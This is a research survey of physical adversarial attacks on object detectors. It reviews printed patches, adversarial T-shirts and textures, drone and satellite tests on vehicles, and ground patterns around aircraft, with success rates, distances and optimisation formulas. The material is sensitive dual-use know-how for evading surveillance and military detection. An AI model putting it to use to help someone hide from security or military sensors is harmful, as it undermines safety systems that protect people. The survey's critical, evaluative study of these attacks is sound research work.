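Printed patterns can hide people from a detector in real footage, but mostly when the person is within a few metres of the camera and the pattern was made for that detector. In the main filmed tests, from 2019 to 2022, such patterns hid the wearer in about half to nine tenths of frames, though the detectors tested are now old. Recent patterns defeat newer detectors in software, but their filmed tests sometimes cover even shorter distances. Vehicles are easier to cover from all sides, and designers of vehicle patterns rely heavily on simulators.

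### From a held board to a T-shirt

Thys and colleagues filmed people holding a printed copy of their 40-centimetre patch and ran YOLOv2 on the footage. They judged that the patch worked quite well if held in the right position, but gave no success rate, distances or frame count for this footage. A guard would easily notice someone holding up a board. As a next step, they suggested printing the patch on a T-shirt.

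Cloth folds and stretches as the wearer moves, which distorts the pattern. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, measured this distortion by printing a checkerboard on a T-shirt and filming people walking in it. Software located the corners of the squares in each frame and compared their positions between frames. It then fitted a thin plate spline, a smooth function that estimates how far every other point on the shirt moved:

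Δ(p) = a₀ + a₁x + a₂y + Σ cᵢ U(|pᵢ − p|), with U(r) = r² log r.

Here p is a point with coordinates x and y, and the pᵢ are the checkerboard corners. The first three terms shift, stretch or slant the whole pattern, and the sum adds local bends around the corners. One function of this form gives the horizontal movement and another gives the vertical. While computing the adversarial pattern, the software bent it in these ways and also varied its size and brightness.

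Xu and colleagues tested the printed shirt in 24 new videos with 928 frames. Each video showed two or three people, one of them in the shirt. A frame counted as a success only if the detector missed the wearer and still found the person in ordinary clothes. For comparison, they printed two other patterns on shirts of the same style.

| Pattern on the shirt | YOLOv2, digital | YOLOv2, filmed | Faster R-CNN, filmed |
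|---|---|---|---|
| Thys and colleagues' method | 24% | 18% | 14% |
| Xu and colleagues' method without folds | 48% | 37% | 26% |
| Xu and colleagues' method with folds | 74% | 57% | 47% |

Modelling the folds in the cloth raised the success rate in filmed tests by about 20 percentage points. The 2019 method, designed for a flat board, rarely worked on cloth. Covering the chest probably explains little of the 57 per cent, since the weaker patterns covered it too.

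The shirt worked well up to about 4 metres from the camera and within 20 degrees of facing it. At 30 degrees the wearer's body hid part of the pattern, and beyond 7 metres the camera could no longer record it clearly. Its success rate fell to 32 per cent when the wearer sat down. Busy backgrounds mattered less, and the shirt still worked in 54 per cent of frames at a crowded crossroads.

These rates depend on a high score threshold of 0.7. The detectors found more than 97 per cent of normally dressed people at that threshold, so the threshold alone didn't cause the misses. But a wearer with a score of 0.65 counted as hidden, even though a system with a threshold of 0.5 would have raised an alert.

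Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, also printed patterns on posters and clothing. Several controls in their digital tests show how much of the effect comes from covering the body. With no patch, a version of Faster R-CNN had an AP of 82.2 for people. A plain grey patch lowered it to 50.0, and a patch trained on YOLOv2 lowered it to 21.5, so covering the torso accounted for more than half of the total fall. The trained pattern mattered much more on YOLOv2 itself, where AP was 63.6 without a patch, 48.0 with the grey patch and 10.7 with the trained one.

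Another of their controls, a crop from a Georges Seurat painting of people with umbrellas in a park, looks much like the patch trained on YOLOv2 but did not consistently do better than plain grey. A pattern that only looks adversarial to a person may have no special effect on a detector.

### Patterns that work from every side

When someone wearing a chest patch turns, the camera records only part of the patch, which may have little effect. Covering the garment with copies of the patch doesn't fully solve this, because the camera often records pieces of several copies. In digital tests on YOLOv2, one copy of Thys and colleagues' patch cut AP from 1.00 to 0.35, while a random crop from a cloth tiled with the same patch cut it only to 0.83.

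Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, instead computed a texture in which any crop should work. It consists of a repeating tile whose opposite edges match. In each round of optimisation, the software tests a randomly placed crop, which may span a join between tiles. Random crops of the finished texture cut AP to 0.36, about as much as the intact 2019 patch did.

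The researchers had T-shirts, skirts and dresses made from printed polyester. Three people wore them while turning slowly 2 metres from a camera, in a laboratory and on a brick path, which gave 192 frames per garment. The success rate is the share of frames in which the detector missed the wearer, averaged over nine score thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. Against YOLOv2, the printed pattern had a success rate of 74 per cent, compared with 9 per cent for a texture of random colours. The rate was close to 100 per cent from the front and back, but lower from the side, where the camera recorded less of the cloth. Garment size mattered for the same reason, with a success rate of 89 per cent for a dress and 29 per cent for a skirt.

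Success against YOLOv2 fell from 79 per cent at 1.6 metres to 26 per cent at 7 metres. For YOLOv3, Hu and colleagues report 70 per cent, but only after shrinking the video frames by half before running the detector, which a real attacker would not be able to do. They shrank the frames because YOLOv3 has separate branches for large, medium and small objects. The texture probably affected mainly the medium branch, and the people in the full-size frames were outside that branch's usual size range.

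Their garments also give one of the few measurements of transfer on film.

| Texture made for | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 74% | 53% | 0% | 18% |
| YOLOv3 | 52% | 70% | 1% | 45% |
| Faster R-CNN | 62% | 24% | 93% | 90% |

The texture made for YOLOv2 failed against Faster R-CNN. A rate of zero across all nine thresholds means that the detector scored the wearer above 0.9 in practically every frame. In Wu and colleagues' software tests, by contrast, YOLO patches worked well against Faster R-CNN, while Faster R-CNN patches worked less well against YOLO. The choice of people may partly explain the difference. Wu and colleagues used everyday photographs in which even a grey patch greatly reduced AP, while Hu and colleagues filmed unobstructed people at close range. An attacker can't safely assume from either study that a pattern made for one detector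 will work against the other.

Movement probably also makes hiding harder. *3D Invisible Cloak* (2020) modelled wrinkles, body curvature and partial blocking of the pattern, and reported success rates against YOLOv2 of up to 100 per cent for people standing still and up to 77 per cent for people moving.

### Wearable patterns in 2026

YOLOv2 and the original Faster R-CNN are about a decade old, so these garment tests are weak evidence about a system installed today. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (Yan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests a patch called TriPatch on eight detectors, including the more recent YOLOv8 and YOLOv9. Like earlier patches, TriPatch lowers the scores of boxes around people. Its loss has two further terms, meant to push the boxes away from the person's true position and to disrupt non-maximum suppression. Yan and colleagues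 argue that if a patch attacks only one stage of detection, the other stages can compensate.

Digital tests compared TriPatch with earlier methods, including AdvPatch (Thys and colleagues), NAP (2021), which makes natural-looking patches, and CAP (Wei and colleagues, 2024), which makes patches that work across cameras. The figures are mean average precision (mAP) on photographs of pedestrians, with the detector's output without a patch counted as 100. Lower figures mean a stronger attack.

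| Patch | YOLOv3 | YOLOv5 | YOLOv8 | YOLOv9 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPatch | 13.9 | 13.4 | 16.2 | 15.8 | 39.4 |
| NAP | 34.9 | 19.8 | 25.5 | 24.1 | 42.5 |
| CAP | 13.5 | 10.8 | 14.7 | 13.9 | 35.7 |
| TriPatch | 12.0 | 6.2 | 7.4 | 7.0 | 28.4 |

The newer YOLO models are clearly vulnerable, and the 2019 method already achieves most of the reduction in mAP. The comparison has no plain patch as a control, but covering the torso alone could hardly reduce mAP to 7. The TriPatch row shows patches trained on the detector under test. How well they transfer is uncertain, because the paper's text and table differ on which detector was the target. Patches trained on other models left Faster R-CNN with an mAP of 32 to 44 under one reading and 1 to 37 under the other.

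For the filmed test, volunteers wore a print 24 centimetres square. The camera was 0.5, 1 or 1.5 metres away, either directly in front or 30 degrees to one side, with 20 trials for each combination. Yan and colleagues report high success rates, with the strongest results at 1 to 1.5 metres. They describe 1.5 metres as far range for surveillance, but a camera on a street pole or a warehouse ceiling is usually several times farther away. The test therefore didn't cover the distances at which the earlier garments failed.

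### What a natural appearance costs

Most of these patterns are bright and strange, so people nearby could notice them. Methods for making naturalistic patches search only among images that look like ordinary pictures. NAP uses a generator, a network trained to turn a list of random numbers into a realistic image. According to *Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection* (2022), the software adjusts those numbers instead of the patch's pixels.

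In *Diffusion to Confusion*, Lin, Chu and colleagues (2023) make patches with a diffusion model, which creates images by removing noise in steps. They start with a picture generated from a text description. In each round, they add noise to the picture, remove it using the same description, and then adjust the picture to lower the detector's score. This keeps the subject recognisable while its details change. They claim their patches look better than those from earlier methods, but they call the strength of the attack only "acceptable".

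In Yan and colleagues' comparison, YOLOv3's mAP was 21 points higher under NAP than under AdvPatch, YOLOv8's was about 9 points higher and Faster R-CNN's was 3 points higher. A natural appearance therefore weakens a patch much more against some detectors than others. Yan and colleagues developed a rival method, however, and may not have tuned NAP as carefully as their own.

A natural appearance doesn't always weaken an attack. *Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches* cites a method based on pictures of flowers that succeeded up to three times as often as an earlier conspicuous patch. That test used image classifiers, though, which are easier to fool than detectors. Making a natural-looking patch also doesn't require access to the target's weights. *Patch of Invisibility* (Lapid, 2023) describes a method that searches a generator's images without using the detector's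 gradients.

### Camouflage for whole vehicles

A car is rigid, and an adversarial texture can cover its doors, roof and bonnet. The main difficulty is that each view shows a different part of the texture, at a different angle and in different light. The designer therefore needs a three-dimensional model of the car and a renderer, software that draws the model as an image.

An ordinary renderer doesn't calculate how a change in the paint on one door would affect the detector's score. *R-PGA* (Lou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes two early workarounds. One team trained a neural network to imitate the renderer, and another used a genetic algorithm, which varies many textures at random and keeps the best. Later methods use differentiable renderers, which calculate how each point of the texture affects each pixel of the image. The software can then calculate how changing the paint would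 change the detector's score.

The calculation then resembles the one for patches, with the random changes replaced by different views of the model:

minimise over T: E over c of [ L( f( R(T, c) + B ) ) ].

T is the texture, R is the renderer, B is the background, f is the detector and L is the attack loss. The condition c includes the camera's height angle, direction and distance, and the lighting.

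Lou and colleagues criticise earlier work for relying on simulators whose cars and light look too simple. A texture optimised in such a simulator may depend on features of the simulated images that real photographs lack. R-PGA instead builds its model from photographs, using 3D Gaussian splatting. This technique represents an object as many small, soft ellipsoids and adjusts them until the rendered images match the photographs.

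In standard Gaussian splatting, the colour of each ellipsoid can depend on the viewing direction, because the method stores reflections and shadows as part of the colour. The optimisation can then give the car one pattern from the left and another from the right, which paint cannot reproduce. R-PGA stores the surface's colour, roughness, metallic quality and orientation separately from the light. The texture therefore stays the same from every side, and the software can test it under different lighting. A second model changes the background to match the new light.

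Optimising a pattern for average performance can leave a few views in which the detector still finds the car. R-PGA searches for these angles and lighting conditions and concentrates on them. Lou and colleagues report that it lowered AP by a further 6.6 per cent compared with the best rival methods in digital tests, and by nearly as much, 6.1 per cent, in physical ones. These modest gains are averages over many conditions, so they don't show how often a particular camera would miss a moving car from start to finish.

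### Why results change with the camera

A camera's resolution and its distance from a printed pattern determine how much of the pattern's detail reaches the detector. If a camera records images 1,920 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view, a 24-centimetre patch facing it spans about 266 pixels at 1.5 metres, 40 at 10 metres and 13 at 30 metres. If the software then shrinks the image to 640 pixels across, the patch spans about 89, 13 and 4 pixels, and almost all of its detail is lost at 30 metres.

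Fine detail can make a pattern work better in digital tests but worse when it is printed and filmed. Xu and colleagues tested two versions of their T-shirt pattern. The less smooth version succeeded in 82 per cent of digital frames but only 51 per cent of filmed ones, while the smoother version succeeded in 74 per cent of digital frames and 57 per cent of filmed ones. They suggest that a real camera doesn't record the sharp details well.

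Each manufacturer's cameras also process images differently. Video compression discards fine detail and usually stores colour more coarsely than brightness. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues measured the effect of compression separately. Xu and colleagues filmed with two models of iPhone, while the surveillance cameras in use vary much more.

Software can predict the effect of light poorly even under controlled conditions. In *Breaking the Illusion* (2024), Schack, Petrovic and Saukh placed a printed patch in a still indoor scene with a bottle, a cup, a tennis racket and a few other objects. The patch was of the kind Lee and Kolter designed to disrupt detection across the whole image. Under a coloured lamp, YOLOv3 had an mAP of 0.40. When the team imitated the lamp in software as closely as they could and inserted the patch digitally, mAP was 0.14, so the digital test greatly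 overstated the attack's effect.

When Schack and colleagues fixed the camera's exposure and brightened the scene until parts of the image turned pure white, the printed patch had no effect, while its digital copy worked at every brightness they tried. They repeated the brightness and colour tests with a second webcam to check that the results weren't specific to one camera. Automatic exposure would avoid some overexposure, but strong sunlight or headlights can still cause it. The researchers didn't test outdoor weather or movement, which would add further differences.

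An attacker can make a pattern less dependent on one camera by simulating different cameras during training, just as earlier methods simulate different angles. CAP is designed to work across cameras. In Yan and colleagues' digital comparison, it did slightly better than AdvPatch on all but one of the eight detectors, so designing a pattern for several cameras need not make it much weaker in digital tests. But the comparison involved no cameras, so it can't show whether CAP works across them.

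### Simulated benchmarks and real filming

Filmed tests are hard to compare because the sun moves, people stand differently and each team uses its own camera. Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024) avoided these differences in *PADetBench* by using CARLA, a driving simulator. They applied published patterns to virtual people and vehicles and ran 48 detectors on the resulting images. They tested each pattern under the same 7,200 combinations of conditions, including ten kinds of weather, eight directions and five distances.

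Most attacks on person detection had success rates below 20 per cent, measured as the proportional fall in the detector's recall. Hu and colleagues' repeating texture was the most effective, and it also did best in their own filmed comparison. Vehicle patterns worked better, reducing detectors' average recall by up to half. One, called ACTIVE, exceeded 70 per cent success against some detectors. Lian and colleagues think vehicle patterns work better because designers optimise them in three dimensions, while most patterns for people are flat patches.

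These rates are lower than those in the original papers. Lian and colleagues attribute this to newer detectors and a wider range of conditions. The simulator may also contribute, since its people, cloth and light differ from those in the photographs designers used to train the patterns. It also leaves out the printer and the real camera, so a low simulated rate doesn't prove that a garment would fail on the street.

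REAP, another benchmark, uses software to insert patches into photographs of real traffic signs. The scenes are more realistic than a simulator's, but the method leaves out printing the patch, and tests on flat signs don't measure how a pattern behaves on a moving person. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026) cite REAP and the work on camera-agnostic patches to argue that success with one camera or at one distance can't support strong claims about real use. Of these methods, only filming includes the cloth, the print and the camera together. Its weakness is its small scale. Hu and colleagues' 192 frames per garment came from three people, and neighbouring frames of one person turning around are not independent tests.

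Lian and colleagues also found that most vehicle patterns worked poorly against the newest detectors, including recent YOLO models. The benchmark reuses existing patterns, many of them made for older models, so it mainly measures how well patterns transfer between detectors, not how robust the new detectors are. When Yan and colleagues trained patches on YOLOv8 and YOLOv9, mAP fell below 8 in software tests. An old adversarial garment will probably fail against a new detector, but someone with a copy of that detector can train a new pattern against it.

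## Do such patterns work from drones, aircraft and satellites?

Printed patterns have sharply lowered a detector's scores for real cars filmed from 40 to 60 metres up, but two other teams found almost no effect when they photographed printed patches from above. The results differ partly because a camera records less of a pattern's detail as it climbs. The main tests used only four full-size vehicles and two die-cast models, and none used a satellite.

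### How much of a pattern the camera records

A patch 1.2 metres wide spans only four pixels in satellite imagery at 30 centimetres per pixel. At the same resolution, a digital patch 160 pixels wide would cover 48 metres of ground, about the length of ten cars. Researchers often choose a patch's size in pixels, so a digital test may use a patch far too large to fit on a vehicle. The table shows how many pixels patterns of different widths span.

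| Width of the pattern | 5.6 cm per pixel (low drone) | 15 cm per pixel (aerial photograph) | 30 cm per pixel (satellite) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m | 3.6 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| 1.2 m | 21 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 m | 36 | 13 | 7 |
| 48 m | 857 | 320 | 160 |

Shrestha and colleagues express the loss of detail as the number of texels, the individual dots of the pattern, that fall within one image pixel:

ρ = Rg / s.

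Here R is the number of texels along one side of the patch, g is the ground sample distance in metres, and s is the length of the side in metres. Their two-metre roof decal has 256 texels per side, and their simulated drone camera records 5.6 centimetres per pixel, which gives

256 × 0.056 / 2.0 = 7.17.

Each image pixel therefore averages about 51 texels, and the pattern's 65,536 texels reach the detector as roughly 1,300 pixels. At 30 centimetres per pixel, ρ would be 38.4 and the pattern would cover only about 44 pixels.

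Printing the pattern more finely doesn't help the attacker, because it raises R and ρ together and leaves the number of image pixels the patch covers unchanged. Only a larger patch, a lower camera or a longer lens changes that number. Shrestha and colleagues blur the pattern to match ρ during training, so that the optimisation can't rely on detail the camera would lose.

At any altitude, though, a 1.2-metre square patch covers just under a fifth of a typical car seen from above. An attacker could use a coarse pattern of a few large blocks, which would survive the averaging, but it is less clear that a few blocks are enough to fool a detector.

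Simulated tests suggest the effect fades quickly with height. Shrestha and colleagues placed their printable decal on three vehicles and tested it on a segmentation model, using views from almost directly overhead.

| Simulated altitude | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 19–30 m | 69.1% |
| 30–40 m | 18.2% |
| 40–50 m | 6.7% |
| 50–63 m | 3.6% |

An ordinary decal of the same size had almost no effect at any height, so covering part of the vehicle doesn't explain the high success rate at the lowest altitudes. Across all altitudes, success also fell as the viewing angle moved away from vertical, from 28.9 per cent within 10 degrees to zero beyond 60 degrees, where the camera views the roof at a slant.

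These figures come from a segmentation model. The four object detectors in the same study missed at most 11 per cent of vehicles at any angle, about as many as with the ordinary decal, and showed no clear trend. The adversarial decal had so little effect on these detectors that altitude could hardly reduce it.

### Printed patches photographed from above

In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested printed patches on and around real cars. Hartnett and colleagues flew a drone over a Jeep in the California desert, and Shrestha and colleagues photographed model vehicles at a scaled distance. Woo and Lee also report physical results, from the same two heights that Du and colleagues used.

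| Study | Camera height | Printed patch | Detector | Control | Physical result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | 40 m (building) and 60 m (drone) | 1.19 × 0.84 m on the roof, or three strips of 3.2 × 0.2 m around the car | YOLOv3 | Random pattern, digital only | Scores fell by 25 to 80% |
| Woo and Lee | As above | As above | YOLOv3 | Random pattern, digital only | Identical to Du and colleagues' |
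| Hartnett and colleagues | Mostly 122 m (drone) | 1.2 m square, on the Jeep or the ground | Four versions of Faster R-CNN | Untrained pattern, digital only | No frame in which a patch worked as intended |
| Shrestha and colleagues | Equivalent to 21–49 m | Scaled copy of a 2 m decal on die-cast vehicles | RetinaNet | Ordinary decal, simulated only | 0 successes in 21 pairs of photographs |

Woo and Lee cite Du and colleagues in their table of physical results, and all eleven scores and both frame totals match those in the earlier paper. The two papers therefore share one set of footage, so the four studies contain only three physical tests. Shrestha and colleagues count Woo and Lee as independent evidence of a gap between digital and physical results, which gives that evidence too much weight.

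Du and colleagues filmed a side street from the tenth floor of a building and a car park from a drone. They had trained their patches on photographs they took of both places beforehand, with full access to the detector. To measure the effect, they divided a car's average objectness score with the printed patch by its average score without one, so a ratio of 0.25 means that the score fell by 75 per cent. The table compares these falls with the ones they measured in software, which are averaged over all cars in the test images.

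| Place and position | Random pattern, digital | Optimised pattern, digital | Optimised pattern, printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street, on the roof | 29% | 71% | 66–80% |
| Street, strips around the car | 22% | 81% | 25% and 57% |
| Car park, on the roof | 51% | 88% | 25%, 49% and 79% |

On the street, the printed roof patches worked about as well as the digital ones, in sun and shade and on both moving and parked cars. A fall of 66 per cent takes a car's score from 0.9 to 0.31, well below a threshold of 0.5. The car park results varied much more between cars. A fall of 25 per cent from 0.9 leaves a score of about 0.67, so the detector would normally still report the car.

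The lack of a control with printed random patterns matters most in the car park. Random patterns added in software lowered scores there by 51 per cent, more than the printed optimised patches did on two of the three cars, so the optimised design may have contributed nothing on those two. On the street, the printed roof patches worked far better than the digital random pattern, so their design probably mattered.

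In a harder test for the attacker, Hartnett and colleagues recorded 22 video sequences of the Jeep driving around a property with buildings, trees and scrub, in bright sun and clouds of dust. In software, their larger patch had cut mAP on aerial photographs of cars from 0.45 to zero, while an untrained pattern of the same size cut it to 0.27. In the desert footage, the printed patches neither produced false boxes nor stopped the detector from finding the Jeep.

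The team then checked whether it had made a mistake. Close-up phone photographs of the printed patches produced many false boxes, and a photograph of a blank wall produced none, so printing had not destroyed the pattern. Digital patches inserted into the desert frames also worked. But a phone photograph of the Jeep with several patches attached produced no false boxes on the patches, which suggested that scale or lighting was the cause.

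RAND's policy report on the same flights, by Zhang and colleagues, is less negative. It describes patches that kept the detector from locating the Jeep correctly at altitudes up to about 100 feet (30 metres). In the published examples, two of the models drew two boxes on the Jeep instead of one at that height. Above that height, the camera could no longer resolve the patterns clearly.

Much of the difference between the two accounts may come from how each defines an effect. Hartnett and colleagues looked for false boxes on the patch or a missing box for the Jeep, so a Jeep with two boxes would not count. An analyst would still receive an alert in the right place. Neither account compares the patches with an ordinary printed poster, which might also have split the box. In both accounts, the patches had no effect at 122 metres, where the drone took most of the footage.

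Shrestha and colleagues avoided flying by shrinking the scene. An object of length L at distance d appears in the image with a length of

L_px = fL / d,

where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. Dividing both L and d by the same number leaves the image size unchanged. The team stuck printed decals on two die-cast vehicles and photographed each with and without the decal, from the same position and seconds apart. In the 21 pairs that matched the simulated range of altitudes, RetinaNet found the vehicle every time, with or without the decal.

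Zero successes in 21 attempts doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. The highest rate consistent with this result at the 95 per cent level is

1 − 0.05^(1/21) = 0.133.

The simulated rate for views from nearly overhead was 0.121. This is below the upper bound of 0.133 for the printed decal, so the test can't show that the printed decal worked less well than the simulated one. That bound also assumes 21 independent attempts, but the photographs came from seven camera positions, each under three kinds of light. If only the seven positions count as independent, the same formula gives a bound of about 0.35.

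One decal did succeed, in a closer photograph that the team excluded because the equivalent altitude was too low. RetinaNet's score for the vehicle fell from 0.570 to 0.356. This fits the altitude trend in the simulation, but one success can't establish a rate. Shrestha and colleagues also warn against applying their bound to full-size vehicles outdoors, because the models leave out real paint, the air between camera and car, and drone movement.

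### Why the results disagree

Scale best explains the failure in the desert. Hartnett and colleagues trained patches 160 or 320 pixels wide. If their drone's camera had the same 84-degree field of view as the one Shrestha and colleagues simulated, a 1.2-metre patch would have spanned about 11 pixels at 122 metres and 43 at 30 metres. They trained one patch with random resizing, but only between half and twice its original size, far less than the fifteenfold reduction from 160 pixels to 11. That may be why the resizing didn't help. Du and colleagues, by contrast, pasted each training patch into the image at roughly the size it would have in the real scene.

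Zhang and colleagues go further and estimate that, in a realistic military setting, a working patch would have to be at least the size of a football field. They seem to assume that a patch always needs about as many pixels as RAND's digital ones had. The detector that Du and colleagues attacked was trained on aerial photographs at about 15 centimetres per pixel. At that resolution, their roof patch would span 8 pixels by 6. If the cars in their footage appeared at a similar size, a patch can work with very few pixels. At a satellite's 30 centimetres per pixel, a patch that must span 8 pixels would be 2.4 metres wide, and one that must span 160 would be 48 metres wide. Du and colleagues present their results as a threat to satellite imagery, but they tested nothing from higher than 60 metres.

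Shrestha and colleagues' decal barely affected detectors, even in simulation. Scale doesn't explain this, because they trained the decal for the right resolution and tested it at heights similar to Du and colleagues'. Their task was harder in other ways, since the decal had to work on vehicles not used in training, resemble an ordinary printed design, and attack a segmentation model and a detector at once. In one comparison with a 1.2-metre patch, the full set of realism limits cut success against the segmentation model from 4.2 to 0.1 per cent.

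Du and colleagues' patches, in contrast, had to work only where the team had collected its training photographs, 780 of the street and 500 of the car park. This is a reasonable model of someone hiding equipment at a fixed base, who can photograph the site from a nearby building or with a drone. It is much less informative about a moving truck, because a patch made for one site and one height can exploit the colours, shadows and object sizes there.

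The detectors also differed in how well they suited their test sites. In Du and colleagues' published examples, YOLOv3 gave unpatched cars scores above 0.9. Hartnett and colleagues' satellite-trained model had an mAP of 0.05 on its own test images, compared with 0.28 for the winner of a public competition on the same collection. It also labeled the Jeep a "haul truck". Hartnett and colleagues deliberately chose imperfect models because they expect many real users to rely on lightly adapted public ones. Digital patches still worked in the desert frames, so a poor fit probably wasn't the main reason the printed ones failed.

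A weak result may also reflect the attacker's method. Shrestha and colleagues' first attempt against the segmentation model UPerNet-Swin-T succeeded in only 0.5 per cent of cases, no better than an ordinary decal. After they corrected a problem in the optimisation, a patch of the same size succeeded in 5.9 per cent. Hartnett and colleagues gave nearly all their patches 150,000 updates, so they didn't lack computing time, but they tried only one attack method. They conjecture that even far greater resources would not produce a patch that works across a wide range of conditions.

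Loss of colour in printing is a weaker candidate. Shrestha and colleagues printed a chart of 216 colours and found that the printed colours were, on average, a little over half as vivid as those requested. They then compared patches limited to the printable colours with patches that could use an ordinary digital palette. The limit reduced the share of vehicles that YOLOv8n missed from 6.2 to 4.4 per cent, the largest change for any of the four detectors. The printable patch was stronger against three of six segmentation models.

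The studies also measure success differently, but this explains little of their disagreement. A fall in score from 0.9 to 0.6 looks like a strong effect in Du and colleagues' ratios, but in a test with a threshold of 0.5 the pattern has failed, because the car is still detected. Most of the street results are large enough to push a car below that threshold. In Shrestha and colleagues' photographs, the average change in score was about 0.01 or less in six of the seven camera positions.

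None of the teams varied these factors one at a time, so how much each contributes remains uncertain. A roof-sized patch can probably hide a car from a low-flying camera when the attacker has the detector, knows the site and trains the patch for the right height. It likely fails quickly when the height is wrong. A convincing test would use full-size cars at several altitudes, with an ordinary printed pattern of the same size as a control.

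### Patterns beside or underneath the object

An attacker may change the ground around a vehicle instead of the vehicle itself. Du and colleagues laid three printed strips around a car, along both sides and one end, and pointed out that a driver could park inside the pattern. Detectors use the surroundings as evidence, so a pattern next to the car can lower its detection score without covering any of it.

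Woo and Lee compared roof patches with two arrangements of strips in new digital tests. Without a patch, the detector's mAP on the street images was 56.2.

| Position of the pattern | mAP, random pattern | mAP, optimised pattern | Fall in objectness, optimised pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the roof | 20.0 | 6.0 | 73% |
| Three strips around the car | 27.3 | 7.5 | 86% |
| Two strips, one on each side | 39.7 | 10.9 | 67% |

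A random pattern on the roof caused nearly three quarters of the total fall in mAP. The three random strips halved mAP even though they lay beside the car. Woo and Lee attribute the fall mainly to the optimised patterns, but almost any conspicuous addition seems to cause much of it. The design more plausibly explains the effect on objectness, because random patterns lowered objectness by only 16 to 29 per cent.

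Woo and Lee conclude that strips around the car work best in software, while the roof patch works best when filmed in the real world. The software result depends on the measure, because the strips lowered objectness most but the roof patch lowered mAP slightly more. On film, the roof patch did better on both of the parked cars that Du and colleagues tested in sunlight with each arrangement. It lowered the score by 75 per cent on the grey car and 71 per cent on the white one, compared with 57 and 25 per cent for the strips.

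Woo and Lee offer a plausible reason, which is that a roof patch stays in the same place on a moving car, while the effect of strips depends on how accurately they line up with the car in the image. A small parking error, a shadow or a change of viewpoint alters that relationship. The strips would also work poorly in satellite imagery, since they are 20 centimetres wide, less than one pixel at 30 centimetres per pixel.

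Work on hiding aircraft began with patches on the aircraft themselves. *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (2020) found that patches much smaller than a plane could hide the whole plane from a detector, and that noise patches of similar size had much less effect. These tests were entirely digital, and the paper recommends testing real patches. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022) notes that several other attacks on aerial detectors had also been tested only digitally, and proposes a method for hiding aircraft in the physical world.

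Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *CBA*, see a dilemma in putting a patch on the target: a small one is hard for the camera to record, and a large one covers the target. Their contextual background attack puts the pattern underneath and around the aircraft. The software combines a picture of the aircraft, A, with a background pattern, B:

P = M · A + (1 − M) · B.

The mask M is 1 on the aircraft and 0 everywhere else. The optimisation changes only B, lowering the average objectness score of all the objects the detector finds and penalising abrupt colour changes. During training, the software pastes these combined pictures next to real aircraft in aerial images, which trains the pattern to hide both aircraft on top of it and aircraft beside it.

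Lian and colleagues report that the method also works on detectors they did not attack directly, but their physical tests used scaled-down aircraft. For a real aircraft 15 metres long, the printed ground would have to cover up to 225 square metres. At 30 centimetres per pixel, the pattern would be about 50 pixels across, large enough that resolution would mostly not be a problem. It would work only while the aircraft was parked on it, and an analyst who opened the image could hardly miss it. Woo and Lee cite a 2025 method meant to balance a background patch's strength against its area.

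### Camouflage for whole vehicles and people

Covering the whole vehicle also gives the pattern more pixels without enlarging the target. At 30 centimetres per pixel, a car seen from above covers about 90 pixels, while a 1.2-metre patch covers 16. The pattern is designed in the same way as ground-level camouflage.

Drone views make this optimisation harder, and *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) identifies two obstacles. When the simulated camera is far away, the vehicle fills few pixels, so each training step adjusts only scattered points of the texture, far fewer than in a close view. Different viewing angles can also pull the same point towards different colours.

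*VFACamou* (2026) applies the approach to clothing for people seen from drones. It renders a human figure from many directions and at several sizes to simulate different altitudes, and lights the figure to match the estimated light in the background image. A further loss term compares each part of the texture with the nearest of several dominant colours in the surroundings, so that different areas can take on different natural colours. Another keeps the colours within a military camouflage palette. Because the altitude changes are simulated, the training can't show how real cloth performs when seen from a real drone.

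Like Lou and colleagues, Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026) have doubts about simulators, which also offer few vehicles and scenes. In *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, they instead edit real photographs, including overhead ones. An image generator first learns to repaint a vehicle in the style of a reference area while keeping its shape and shading. A second round of training adds a loss that lowers the detector's score.

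The reference area can be the ground right next to the vehicle, which gives a close match but would require repainting whenever the vehicle moved. It can also be something common to that type of scene, so that one style suits many locations. Fang and colleagues report that AP at an overlap requirement of 0.50 fell by more than 38 per cent, and they describe the transfer to the physical world as promising. But the main results are digital, and the generator produces a new picture of each vehicle from one viewpoint. Someone would still have to turn that picture into a single coat of paint that works from every direction.

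*Fully Covered Adversarial Camouflage Against Remote Sensing Detection* (2025), from the Harbin Institute of Technology, makes the strongest claim for full camouflage. It simulates reflections and the scattering of light in the air, and trains the texture at a series of distances. It reports tests in software and in the physical world, with a success rate over time of 84.5 per cent. AP on detectors the designers had no access to was on average 18.4 per cent lower than with earlier methods. These results suggest that a larger pattern trained for several distances can overcome some of the limits that made the desert patches fail. A full repaint changes a vehicle's appearance far more than a roof patch does, so tests need an ordinary paint scheme with the same coverage as a control.

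## Do attacks survive tracking over time and the use of several kinds of sensor?

Most patterns that researchers have filmed would probably not hide a person or vehicle from a tracker for long, because they fail in too many frames. Attacks aimed at the tracker can break or swap the identities it assigns, but the system usually still detects the object. A second sensor helps when it measures something that the pattern doesn't change. Newer patterns designed to fool both visible and thermal cameras weaken that protection, though physical tests of them have covered only short distances and few people.

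### How a tracker links detections into a path

A tracker keeps a record of each object's position, size and speed in the image. For each new frame, it predicts where each object should be, usually with a Kalman filter, which combines a motion estimate with noisy measurements. It compares the predicted boxes with the detector's new boxes, normally by their overlap (IoU), and chooses the pairing with the smallest total mismatch. It then corrects each object's record using the matched box and gives that box the object's existing identity number.

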